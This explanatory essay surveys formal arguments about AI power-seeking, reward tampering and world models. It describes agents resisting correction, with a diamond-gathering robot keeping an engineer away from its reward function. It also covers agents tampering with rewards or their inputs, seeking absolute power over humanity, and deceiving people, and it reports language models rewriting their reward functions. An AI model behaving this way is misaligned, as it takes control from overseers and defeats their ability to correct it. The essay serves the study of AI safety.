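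Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that give Sia more choices later, because more of the plans Sia might prefer begin with such an action. The two biases can conflict, since an attempt to seize power might lead to many later choices but leave a great deal to chance. Gallow wrote in the discussion of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?* that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. His finding that Sia tends to preserve its present desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

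The obvious objection to Gallow's way of spreading probabilities over desires is that similar outcomes usually have similar value. Gallow has invited critics who dislike his approach to propose a better one. They could say that most goals involve physical things that take resources to make or protect, which would bring back a general reason to acquire resources. That may be true, but it is a substantive claim about what AI systems will want. Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that we can't derive problematic power-seeking without such claims.

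### Absolute power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He criticizes the earlier theorems for assuming that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, and for making detailed assumptions about its environment. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree, whose branches depend on its choices or on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function over the outcomes is random. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, and no region of possible utility functions has zero probability.

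Within this model, Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence and several notions of power, and finds that each notion is convergent to some degree. But none of these notions ranks every pair of options. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option with three possible outcomes and a risky one with ten, and the better choice may depend on what the agent wants.

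The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power. If each agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0, an agent with absolute power gets 1, because it can bring about whichever outcome it likes best. No other option can be better, whatever the agent's goal is, so we don't need a measure over goals. An attempt to gain absolute power that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected utility of at least *p*, so it is better than not trying whenever *p* is greater than *v*, the utility the agent would otherwise expect. For example, an attempt with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any agent that would otherwise expect a utility below 0.9.

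This is probably the best answer to Thorstad's demand for an argument that reaches catastrophe, since absolute power includes power over humanity. But whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on *v*, which depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants to turn as much of the galaxy as possible into diamonds has a *v* close to 0 while humans control the resources. An agent that wants only to cure one disease, and gains nothing more after that, might have a *v* of 0.95 because it can work with people in the ordinary way.

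The calculation also assumes that power lets the agent reach its favourite outcome. If that outcome requires people to stay in control throughout, the agent can't reach it by taking control from them, no matter how many resources it acquires.

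## Reward tampering and how the agent evaluates its future

An agent that cares about its own reward has a more direct reason to take control from people, because people control the reward. *Reward tampering* means gaining reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. Many researchers call it *wireheading* and compare it to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep.

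The informal claim is that any sufficiently capable reward maximizer will tamper with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a recent version. A bear that does a trick to get a fish may just associate the trick with the fish, but a smarter agent would understand that its reward is a number in a computer's memory and that it could write the number itself. The paper calls tampering "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously. It adds that the prospect of tampering later would give the agent a reason to preserve itself and to deceive people until then.

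In his work on AI drives, Omohundro argued instead that an agent will protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. By that reasoning, a chess program should refuse to replace "win at chess" with "always be satisfied". Both arguments start from a capable agent that maximizes something, but they make opposite predictions about the same choice.

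### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau stated the tampering argument mathematically. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter the observations it receives. According to Bill Hibbard's summary in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), they argued that a reinforcement learning agent will choose to use the box because it then gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whereas without the box it averages less than 1.

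The agent can have reason to search for a box even if it isn't sure that one exists. Suppose it normally receives 0.6 points per step, has 10,000 steps left, and assigns a 1% chance to finding a box if it searches for ten steps. It would give up 6 points by searching. A box would add 0.4 points to every remaining step, or nearly 4,000 in total, so a 1% chance of finding one adds about 40 points on average.

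Hibbard points out that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. They also don't cover every agent. According to his later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ring and Orseau expected an agent that tries to predict its observations to use the box, because the box makes them more predictable. But they did not expect an agent that seeks out what it doesn't yet know to use the box consistently.

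*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, separates the reward a person means to send from the reward the agent observes. The person looks at the state of the world *s* and sends an inner reward *u*(*s*). The agent observes *d*(*u*(*s*)), where *d* is any change the agent has made to the signal. If the agent rewires its sensor to always report 1, *d* turns every inner reward into 1. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes gains from this, while one that maximizes *u*(*s*) gains nothing.

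### Three ways to evaluate a future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) resolved the remaining conflict with Omohundro's argument using a model in which each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent can select any utility function at any time, which is a deliberate overestimate of what a real system could do.

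They compare three agents:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function, and correctly predicts that a different function would make it act differently.
- An *ignorant* agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but plans as if it will keep acting on that function whatever happens.

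In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. If it types a certain command instead of a move, its utility function changes to one that always returns 1. Typing the command is optimal for the hedonistic agent, because a utility of 1 at every step gives the highest possible total. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to typing it and not typing it, so it may modify itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that typing the command would make its later self stop trying to win, so it doesn't type it.

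Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the original utility function. Their theorem for realistic agents still improves on an earlier result by Hibbard, who proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Ignorant agents also have such a policy, because not modifying themselves is one of their equally good options. The new theorem shows that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, so safety doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

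### Ten steps of diamonds

A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and can gather one diamond per step, for a reward of 1 each. Before it starts, it can replace its reward function with one that gives a reward of 100 at every step, whatever it does. The change takes no time, and afterwards the robot has no reason to gather diamonds, so assume it gathers none.

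| Agent | Value of gathering diamonds | Value of tampering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (hedonistic) | 10 | 1,000 | Tampers |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Declines |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

The standard agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive. The realistic agent counts diamonds, because its current reward function rewards them, and expects to gather none after that function changes. The ignorant agent also counts diamonds, but assumes it would keep gathering them after the change.

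The realistic agent declines only because the change would alter its behaviour. If the new function gave a reward of 100 for each diamond, the robot would gather ten diamonds either way, so the realistic agent would be indifferent too.

This caution also makes the realistic agent resist correction. Suppose the company realizes that it should have asked for rubies and sends an engineer to correct the reward function. The realistic agent expects to gather no diamonds if she succeeds and ten if she doesn't, so it tries to keep her away. It would do so even if this took three steps, because it would still expect seven diamonds. The calculation is the same as before because it doesn't include who made the change or why. The ignorant agent expects ten diamonds whether or not the engineer succeeds. If blocking her would take even one step, it would expect only nine, so it lets her in.

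Everitt and colleagues list related problems. A realistic agent that learns its goal by updating its utility function has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Such an agent may also remove its tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

The realistic agent, which judges the future by its current reward function, is a counterexample to the claim that every capable maximizer will tamper. The claim could be narrowed to exclude such agents from the definition of a reward maximizer, but it would then cover only agents that count rewards after the change, and would be almost true by definition. The question is then whether people will build or train agents that count rewards after the change.

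### Causal influence diagrams

A calculation like the one for the diamonds covers a single case. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) used *causal influence diagrams* in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to find out more generally when an agent has a reason to tamper. These diagrams show what an agent can affect and what it is trying to increase. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other variables, and diamond shapes for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

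In a diagram of the diamond robot, one chain of arrows runs like this:

decision → diamonds gathered → reward

A second chain avoids the diamonds:

decision → reward function at the next step → reward

An agent can have an *instrumental goal* to influence something, meaning a reason to influence it as a means to reward, only if that thing lies on a chain from a decision to a reward. This holds however capable the agent is. The diagrams can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but they can't prove that one is present, because the agent may have no reason to use a chain that exists. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has nothing to gain from tampering.

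In the plain-language post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Ramana Kumar and Hutter explain that a clear design principle saves developers from guessing which agents are safe. Under their principle, *current-reward-function optimization*, the agent simulates possible futures at each step and scores them all with its current reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed this in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own source code.

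The principle removes the arrow from the next step's reward function to the reward. For a realistic agent, a longer chain remains:

decision → reward function at the next step → next action → diamonds gathered → reward

This chain gives the agent a reason to keep the engineer away. An ignorant agent's planning leaves out this chain too, because it assumes that today's reward function will determine its later actions. Ignorance was mainly a source of accidents in the 2016 analysis, but it is a design option in the 2021 paper. Developers may prefer a realistic agent if they fear accidental changes to the reward function, or an ignorant one if they expect to correct it.

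Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object. The standard agent uses the tiles to make both rewarding and gathers both. The realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles and gathers rocks. The ignorant agent has no reason to avoid the user or visit the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

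Drawing the diagrams also exposed assumptions that are easy to miss. The proof for realistic agents needs three:

- The reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people could inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- The reward function gives no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.
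- The reward for a situation depends on the state of the world, and not on which reward function the agent has at the time.

The proof for ignorant agents doesn't need the assumption about information. Everitt and colleagues expect many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions, and recommend checking case by case.

What counts as tampering also depends on someone deciding which parts of the environment belong to the reward function and are off limits to the agent. An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't include this distinction, so it treats a tile that changes the reward for rocks like any other tile. In systems that learn from human feedback, every conversation with a user can influence later feedback, so developers have to decide which influence is legitimate.

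### Deceiving the reward function

Even an agent that never changes its reward function can feed it false information. A self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, and then stop driving. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's *input*.

Suppose the diamond robot's reward function gives a reward of 1 at each step for every diamond in the camera image, and normally only one is in view. The robot could tape a photograph of 100 diamonds to the lens and receive 1,000 over ten steps instead of 10. Evaluating the future with the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function also counts diamonds in a photograph.

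If the robot navigates with the same camera, the photograph also blocks the robot's view, which gives the robot some reason to keep the lens clear. A separate camera for the reward function would remove that disadvantage and make tampering more attractive.

One solution is a reward function that depends on the robot's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a function that rewards the robot only while it follows that policy gives it no reason to tamper. But Rohin Shah's utility function for the twitching robot worked in the same way, and a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly.

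*Belief-based rewards*, which Hibbard proposed, are more useful. The reward depends on the robot's own estimate of how many diamonds it has gathered instead of on the camera image. A robot that tapes a photograph of diamonds to its lens earns nothing extra, because its estimate accounts for the fact that the pictured diamonds are not in the goal area.

The reward function has to interpret the estimate correctly. One version of the robot's model of the world might represent 90% confidence that it has a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version, after more training, might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A realistic agent might resist further training of its model for this reason, while an ignorant agent would not. Everitt and colleagues think that belief-based rewards can solve the problem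 if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs accurately and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Developers would therefore need a dependable way to read what a trained network believes.

### Agents that learn what to want

An agent could also treat its goal as a fixed fact that it doesn't yet know. It would then welcome a correction as information. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what can go wrong when an agent learns its reward function while also trying to maximize it.

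The paper's example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. Whichever parent the child asks, that parent's answer determines the child's goal.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's policy affects the reward function it expects to end up with. If both parents would give the same answer, and the child doesn't know which, asking either one just reveals a fact. That process is *uninfluenceable*, because the right goal depends only on the environment.

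In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The child can't push the expected answer towards banking, so the process is *unriggable*. But if the parents disagree, the child still determines the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

An unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and by default the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because White and Black each have a 50% chance of being the rewarded side whether or not the agent reverses the rule. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will reverse it.

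Riggable processes are worse still. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the doctor's reward of 1. Yet asking her lowers the child's reward by a point whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent give up reward in this way. They also prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. That behaviour can still be undesirable, as the chess agent shows, because the goals in the matching uninfluenceable process may not be the ones the designers had in mind.

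They then trained agents on a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move cost 0.1. They compared agents that followed the parents' answers with *counterfactual* agents, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if they went straight to her. They also scored both kinds by the mother's answer:

| What the parents would say | Agent that adopts the answer it hears | Counterfactual agent |
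|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother first, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent already knows the answer, but the answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. In the second, the agent never asks because it knows that asking would give it the harder goal.

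The counterfactual design works for any learning process. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function people put in an envelope an hour from now could put in its own. If it is told instead to maximize the function people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

This solution makes correction a problem again. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must get much of it right in advance. Everitt and colleagues propose a combination in which the agent learns about a fixed goal but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process, so it has no reason to prevent such a change. They also warn that an agent eager to learn what people want might get the information by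 unacceptable means, such as forceful interrogation.

In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Armstrong shows informally how to translate between his reward learning framework and the reward tampering framework. The frameworks differ mainly in whether they treat the user's true reward function as a separate variable or as part of the environment.

### Cohen's six assumptions

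Most of these designs assume that developers can give an agent a particular reward function or learning process. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne considered an agent in an unfamiliar environment that has to work out where its rewards come from. Their paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably tamper with its rewards, with catastrophic results.

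Suppose the diamond robot has always received a reward when it gathered a diamond. Its experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward comes from diamonds and the hypothesis that reward comes from a signal reaching a certain part of its computer. The robot can test them by showing the camera a photograph of a diamond. If the photograph produces a reward, the robot learns that controlling the signal is enough to get reward.

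Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists the six assumptions behind the conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't have a large inductive bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal.
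4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win.

The assumptions about rich actions and winning games connect tampering to catastrophe. In a popular version on the website Startup Daily, the agent wants to keep the number 1 in front of a camera forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans, so it competes with people for all the energy on Earth.

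The list is useful because each assumption suggests a way to avoid the conclusion. Cohen expects an agent that has only seen chessboards to strongly favor the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because a world that contains only a chessboard is much simpler to describe than one that also contains a computer. An agent that cares only about the near future would lose a larger share of its reward to each experiment. An agent confined to a sealed room with its operator might have no way to reach the signal.

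Cohen thinks developers will rarely choose such designs unless they are worried about this argument. He gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by careless developers would violate at least one of the six assumptions. He adds up all the routes to survival he can think of, using estimates he calls deliberately optimistic, and still arrives at a 39% chance of existential catastrophe if people deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. The assumptions are explicit, but these probabilities are his own judgements.

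Cohen is unimpressed by current-reward-function optimization. He argues that an agent that already knows its reward function has no need to model it as something that could change, so tampering with the reward function is a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. He sees input tampering as the real danger, and claims that the solution proposed by Everitt and colleagues works only if the developers supply a perfect model of the environment. But their paper discusses unknown environments and predictive models that the agent learns. The solution does require a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs, and Cohen's doubts are better directed at whether anyone can build one.

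Cohen also answers critics who, like Turner, deny that reward is the optimization target of a trained agent. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to find out what produces reward and then do that. An agent that does well at every kind of task must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and Cohen expects it to discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. The example makes a good case that the agent would have this ability, but a weaker case that it would use the strategy everywhere, since a person who learns to score points in a new game doesn't usually look for a way to edit the scoreboard. Cohen would answer that humans have innate drives that a pure reinforcement learner lacks.

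### Experiments on language models

Evidence from language models is still limited. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) examines two studies in its section on reward hacking, a broader term for earning reward in unintended ways. It calls their combined evidence a weak but consistent sign that models do this.

In the older study, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to game the task. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions in an environment they had not trained on. They did so less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining them not to game the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

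Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also exploit flaws in how a task is specified. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats this as related to reward tampering but distinct from it. According to the review, it is established that models can behave in these ways, and the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions, since the curriculum used by Denison and colleagues may never arise in ordinary training.

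Researchers now also study tampering that happens during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model is trained by reinforcement learning with permission to change the environment that evaluates its answers, so it can make the evaluator return high scores for wrong solutions. This setup is meant to make reward hacking easy to observe, and the paper doesn't present it as typical of commercial coding systems. The paper investigates remedies that change the model's internal representations, although denying the model access to the tests would usually be easier.

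None of the formal agents describes the models of Denison and colleagues well. A standard agent that knew it could earn 1,000 instead of 10 would tamper every time, but the models almost never did. A realistic agent with a goal that tampering would undermine should never tamper. The ignorant agent is indifferent when it loses nothing by tampering, so it could tamper occasionally, but the theory doesn't predict how often. All three agents choose by comparing the values of possible futures, and a tampering rate below 1% doesn't show that the models did. They may have learned a general habit of exploiting flaws that only sometimes extends to the reward function. They may also have failed to notice most of their opportunities.

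The standard agent describes the training procedure better. If a model changes its evaluator during reinforcement learning, the algorithm updates the model using the changed evaluator's score. Even if the model tampered in only one attempt out of 200, each success would make tampering more likely. The model could therefore come to tamper habitually without ever having planned to increase its future reward.

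Experiments could distinguish these possibilities by giving a model two separate choices. The first is whether to accept a change that increases its reward but would make later versions of it abandon the task. The second is whether to stop its developers from correcting its reward function, which would make it do the task slightly worse. A standard agent would accept the change, and would block the correction only if it expected more reward that way. A realistic agent would refuse the change and block the correction. An ignorant agent would have no preference about the change but would allow the correction. A model with a narrower habit might behave like one agent in familiar programming tasks and like another elsewhere.

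## The good regulator theorem and what counts as a model

An agent that deliberately tampers with its reward has to predict what the tampering will do. Arguments about AI systems that deceive people or make long-term plans likewise assume that a capable system contains a *world model*, an internal representation of its environment that it can use to predict the effects of its actions. Developers often train systems without building in such a model, so these arguments are incomplete without a reason to expect that one will develop anyway.

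People often cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Its conclusion is the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If this were true, nobody could build, train or evolve a successful controller without also producing a model of whatever it controls. Conant and Ashby applied the theorem to the brain, writing that "there can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

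"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much weaker claim than its title. Among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest ones always respond to the same disturbance with the same action.

### What the proof shows

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The *disturbance*, S, is whatever varies outside the hunter's control, such as the bird's angle and the wind. The *regulator* is the hunter, who responds with an action R. S and R determine the *outcome* Z, a hit or a miss. The paper first separates disturbances from their effects on the system, but the proof uses only the effects, so we can let S stand for both.

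We would normally call the hunter successful if he hits the bird. The theorem uses a different standard, under which the best regulator is the one with the lowest *outcome entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is:

H(Z) = sum over outcomes z of P(z) × log₂(1/P(z))

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on which outcomes anyone wants, so a hunter who always misses has an outcome entropy of 0, just like one who always hits.

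The first step of the proof is to show that, under the best regulator, the disturbance determines the outcome. Suppose three disturbances, 0, 1 and 2, are equally likely. A regulator produces outcome 0 after disturbance 0 and outcome 1 after disturbance 1. After disturbance 2, it tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to outcome 0 and one that leads to outcome 1. Each outcome then has probability 1/2, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the regulator always chose outcome 0 after disturbance 2, the probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy would fall to 0.92 bits. Moving probability from one outcome to another that is already at least as likely always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that tosses such a coin can't be the best one.

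The best regulator can still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and remove it by always picking one of the two. That leaves a rule *h* that assigns one action to each disturbance, so R = *h*(S). They call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that more complicated regulators can be just as successful without being models in this sense. They also remark that "isomorphism" has so many possible definitions that one could make almost any assertion, including their paper's title, true by adjusting the definitions.

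### A regulator that mirrors S and one that ignores it

Suppose the disturbance and the action can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is (S + R) mod 3, the remainder when we divide S + R by 3. The three disturbances are equally likely. A regulator that keeps the outcome at 0 has to act as follows:

| Disturbance S | Action R | Outcome (S + R) mod 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

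The best regulator in this case takes a different action for each value of the disturbance S, and its outcome entropy is 0. A regulator that always took the same action would produce three equally likely outcomes, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Anyone who sees the best regulator's action can work out what S was, so it is at least reasonable to say that its actions carry a model of S.

If we add a fourth action, "off", which makes the outcome 0 whatever the disturbance, a regulator that always chooses "off" also has an outcome entropy of 0. It satisfies the theorem too, because it assigns one action to each disturbance. But its action carries no information about S, and it would work just as well if it couldn't detect S.

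This is a counterexample to the inference from "good regulator" to "model", so formalization weakened the original claim. A good regulator has to track its environment in the first case, where no single action works for every disturbance, but not in the second, where one does.

### Perfect information and a weak definition

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. One of his criticisms is that Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that learns about disturbances through some input, but their proof lets it respond directly to the system, S, and so assumes it has perfect information about S. A regulator that simply copied S would count as a model of a very complicated system, even though it had been given S directly.

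The theorem still holds if the regulator receives an input X that contains enough information to work out S. Suppose a screen shows a number X between 0 and 999, and S is its remainder after division by 3. The best regulator in the first case above must respond in the same way to 4 and 7, because both leave a remainder of 1. One regulator might divide X by 3 and choose an action based on the remainder. Another might look up X in a table that lists an action for each of the thousand numbers. They behave identically, but only the first calculates S. As Wentworth points out, the theorem shows that the best simple regulator is *equivalent* to one that reconstructs the state of the system, not that it does so internally.

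The mathematician John Baez criticized the theorem in a 2016 blog post. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, cite him and Wentworth for the point that, even in the original paper's own terms, the proof covers only some good regulators, although that paper's title refers to every one.

Many ordinary controllers measure the outcome they control instead of the disturbances that affect it. A thermostat, for example, measures the room temperature but not the weather. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation. They regard it as inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond, and they focus on regulators that detect the cause directly.

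### What people have used the theorem to claim

Imran Thobani lists several uses of the theorem in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. Martin Seligman and other psychologists cited it as proof that the brain needs an internal model, by which they meant something that can simulate possible futures. An advice paper for new robotics graduate students cited it to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. Neither conclusion follows, since the regulator that always chooses "off" is optimal but can't simulate anything.

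One argument on alignment forums is that, by the theorem, an AI that acts in the world must contain a model of human values, or even of human intelligence. The reasoning is that the outcomes such an AI affects also depend on what people do, so it is in effect a regulator of a system that includes them.

The theorem also doesn't show that an AI must model what people value in order to regulate outcomes well. A locked door regulates who enters a building, and it produces the same outcome whoever tries the handle. An AI could likewise make outcomes very predictable by taking away people's influence over them, and it would then need no model of what people value. The standard of low entropy also doesn't distinguish outcomes that people want from outcomes they would hate. An AI that serves people well may need to know a great deal about them, but that is because they want different things at different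 times, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### A note written before the task is known

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. The setup splits the regulator's information into two parts. The regulator first receives some data and keeps a summary of it. It then receives information about which task it faces, and has to act using only that and the summary.

Suppose an agent reads one of four weather reports in the morning. Reports A and B each imply a 20% chance of rain, report C implies 50%, and report D implies 80%. The agent can write a short note before it loses the report. In the afternoon, someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

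If the ticket always costs 40 cents, the note only has to record "buy" or "don't buy". Reports C and D can share a note, although they imply different chances of rain. Now suppose the price may be 35 or 65 cents, and the agent doesn't learn which until the afternoon. It should buy at 35 cents after either C or D, but at 65 cents only after D. The note now has to distinguish 20%, 50% and 80%. It doesn't have to distinguish A from B, because the best decision is the same after either report at any price. The shortest note that always leads to the best decision therefore has exactly one version for each probability of rain.

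Wentworth proves this in general. The summary has to match the probabilities that the regulator should assign to the possible states of the system given its data, under four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
- Its information arrives in stages, so it has to store something.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
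- The later information can select from a rich enough set of tasks. For any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task must call for different decisions.

This repairs the claim by adding premises. An agent with one fixed task needs to store only its decision, but it needs a model when it has to prepare for many tasks. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a forum post that responds to Wentworth, similarly argues that an agent with a fixed aim only needs to know how much utility each policy would bring. It doesn't need a model of everything that produces the utility, which is why reinforcement learning can succeed without one. The post regards regulator theorems as close to trivial. A reply, apparently by Wentworth, agrees about the original theorem and partly agrees about his own version.

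Other readers drew stronger conclusions. One commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* was amazed by what could be proved, at least under plausible conditions. The commenter's example was that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments to do something like maximizing expected utility.

Wentworth assumes the part about expected utility, so his proof can't support it. The rest depends on how closely a trained network meets the conditions. No large network makes perfect decisions, and even small imperfections can leave gaps in the model. For example, an agent that uses the same note for reports C and D might pay 65 cents for a ticket worth 50. If tickets cost 65 cents on only one day in a thousand, it would lose far less than a cent a day on average, so training would do little to make it distinguish C from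 D.

The proof also leaves open how the agent encodes the probabilities. The notes could be "1", "2" and "3", with a table that lists what to do at each price. Such notes carry all the relevant information about rain, but nobody could use them to predict the weather without knowing the code.

### Springs, rocks and the internal model principle

In the 1970s, control theorists developed the *internal model principle*, a more rigorous relative of the good regulator theorem. Suppose a machine has to cancel a steady hum and can detect only the hum that remains. Once it succeeds, it detects nothing but must still produce the cancelling sound, so something inside it must keep oscillating at the frequency of the hum. A forum post called *The Internal Model Principle* explains the theorem as a first step towards finding out whether alignment researchers could use it to predict the internal structure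 of agents. According to the post, the usual statement of the principle needs a lot of explanation.

Thobani examines a general version of the principle that defines a model more strictly than Conant and Ashby do. Each state of the outside system must correspond to a different state of the controller, which rules out a controller that never changes. The controller's next state must also follow from its present one.

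Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumps that gradually level out. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states mirror the ground's states and fit the definition. But the spring predicts nothing, because it has information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it.

The definition could also require that the outside system no longer affects the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani gives a counterexample of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, while a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as the decay of radioactive atoms. Its location shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its clock shows how many waves have come since, so together they determine the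 height of the current wave. If we sort the rock's states into two groups by the current wave height they indicate, the groups mirror the waves exactly, and the rock satisfies the definition.

Thobani concludes that a mapping between two systems is too easy to find to count as a model. To have a genuine model, a controller should contain predictions about the outside system and use them to guide its actions. By this standard, even the regulator that mirrored S in the earlier example has no model, because it reads S directly and predicts nothing.

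Another option is to accept a broad definition of "model" and give up the conclusions people drew from it. But anyone who cites a theorem then has to say which definition it uses. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), AI researchers still use "world model" for several things, including predictors of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators.

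### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial and prove a theorem that applies to every good regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, the agent and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would after seeing the same evidence, except that the agent may forget details, and they must always imply that the agent is meeting its goal.

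Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat reads the temperature after each change, and turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 22 degrees.

An observer can attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. With the heater on, a person who believed the room was at 19 or 20 degrees would expect it to reach 20 or 21 a minute later. If the thermometer then showed 21, that person would know the exact temperature. The thermostat turns the heater off, and its attributed belief becomes "21 or 22", which is less precise but still correct.

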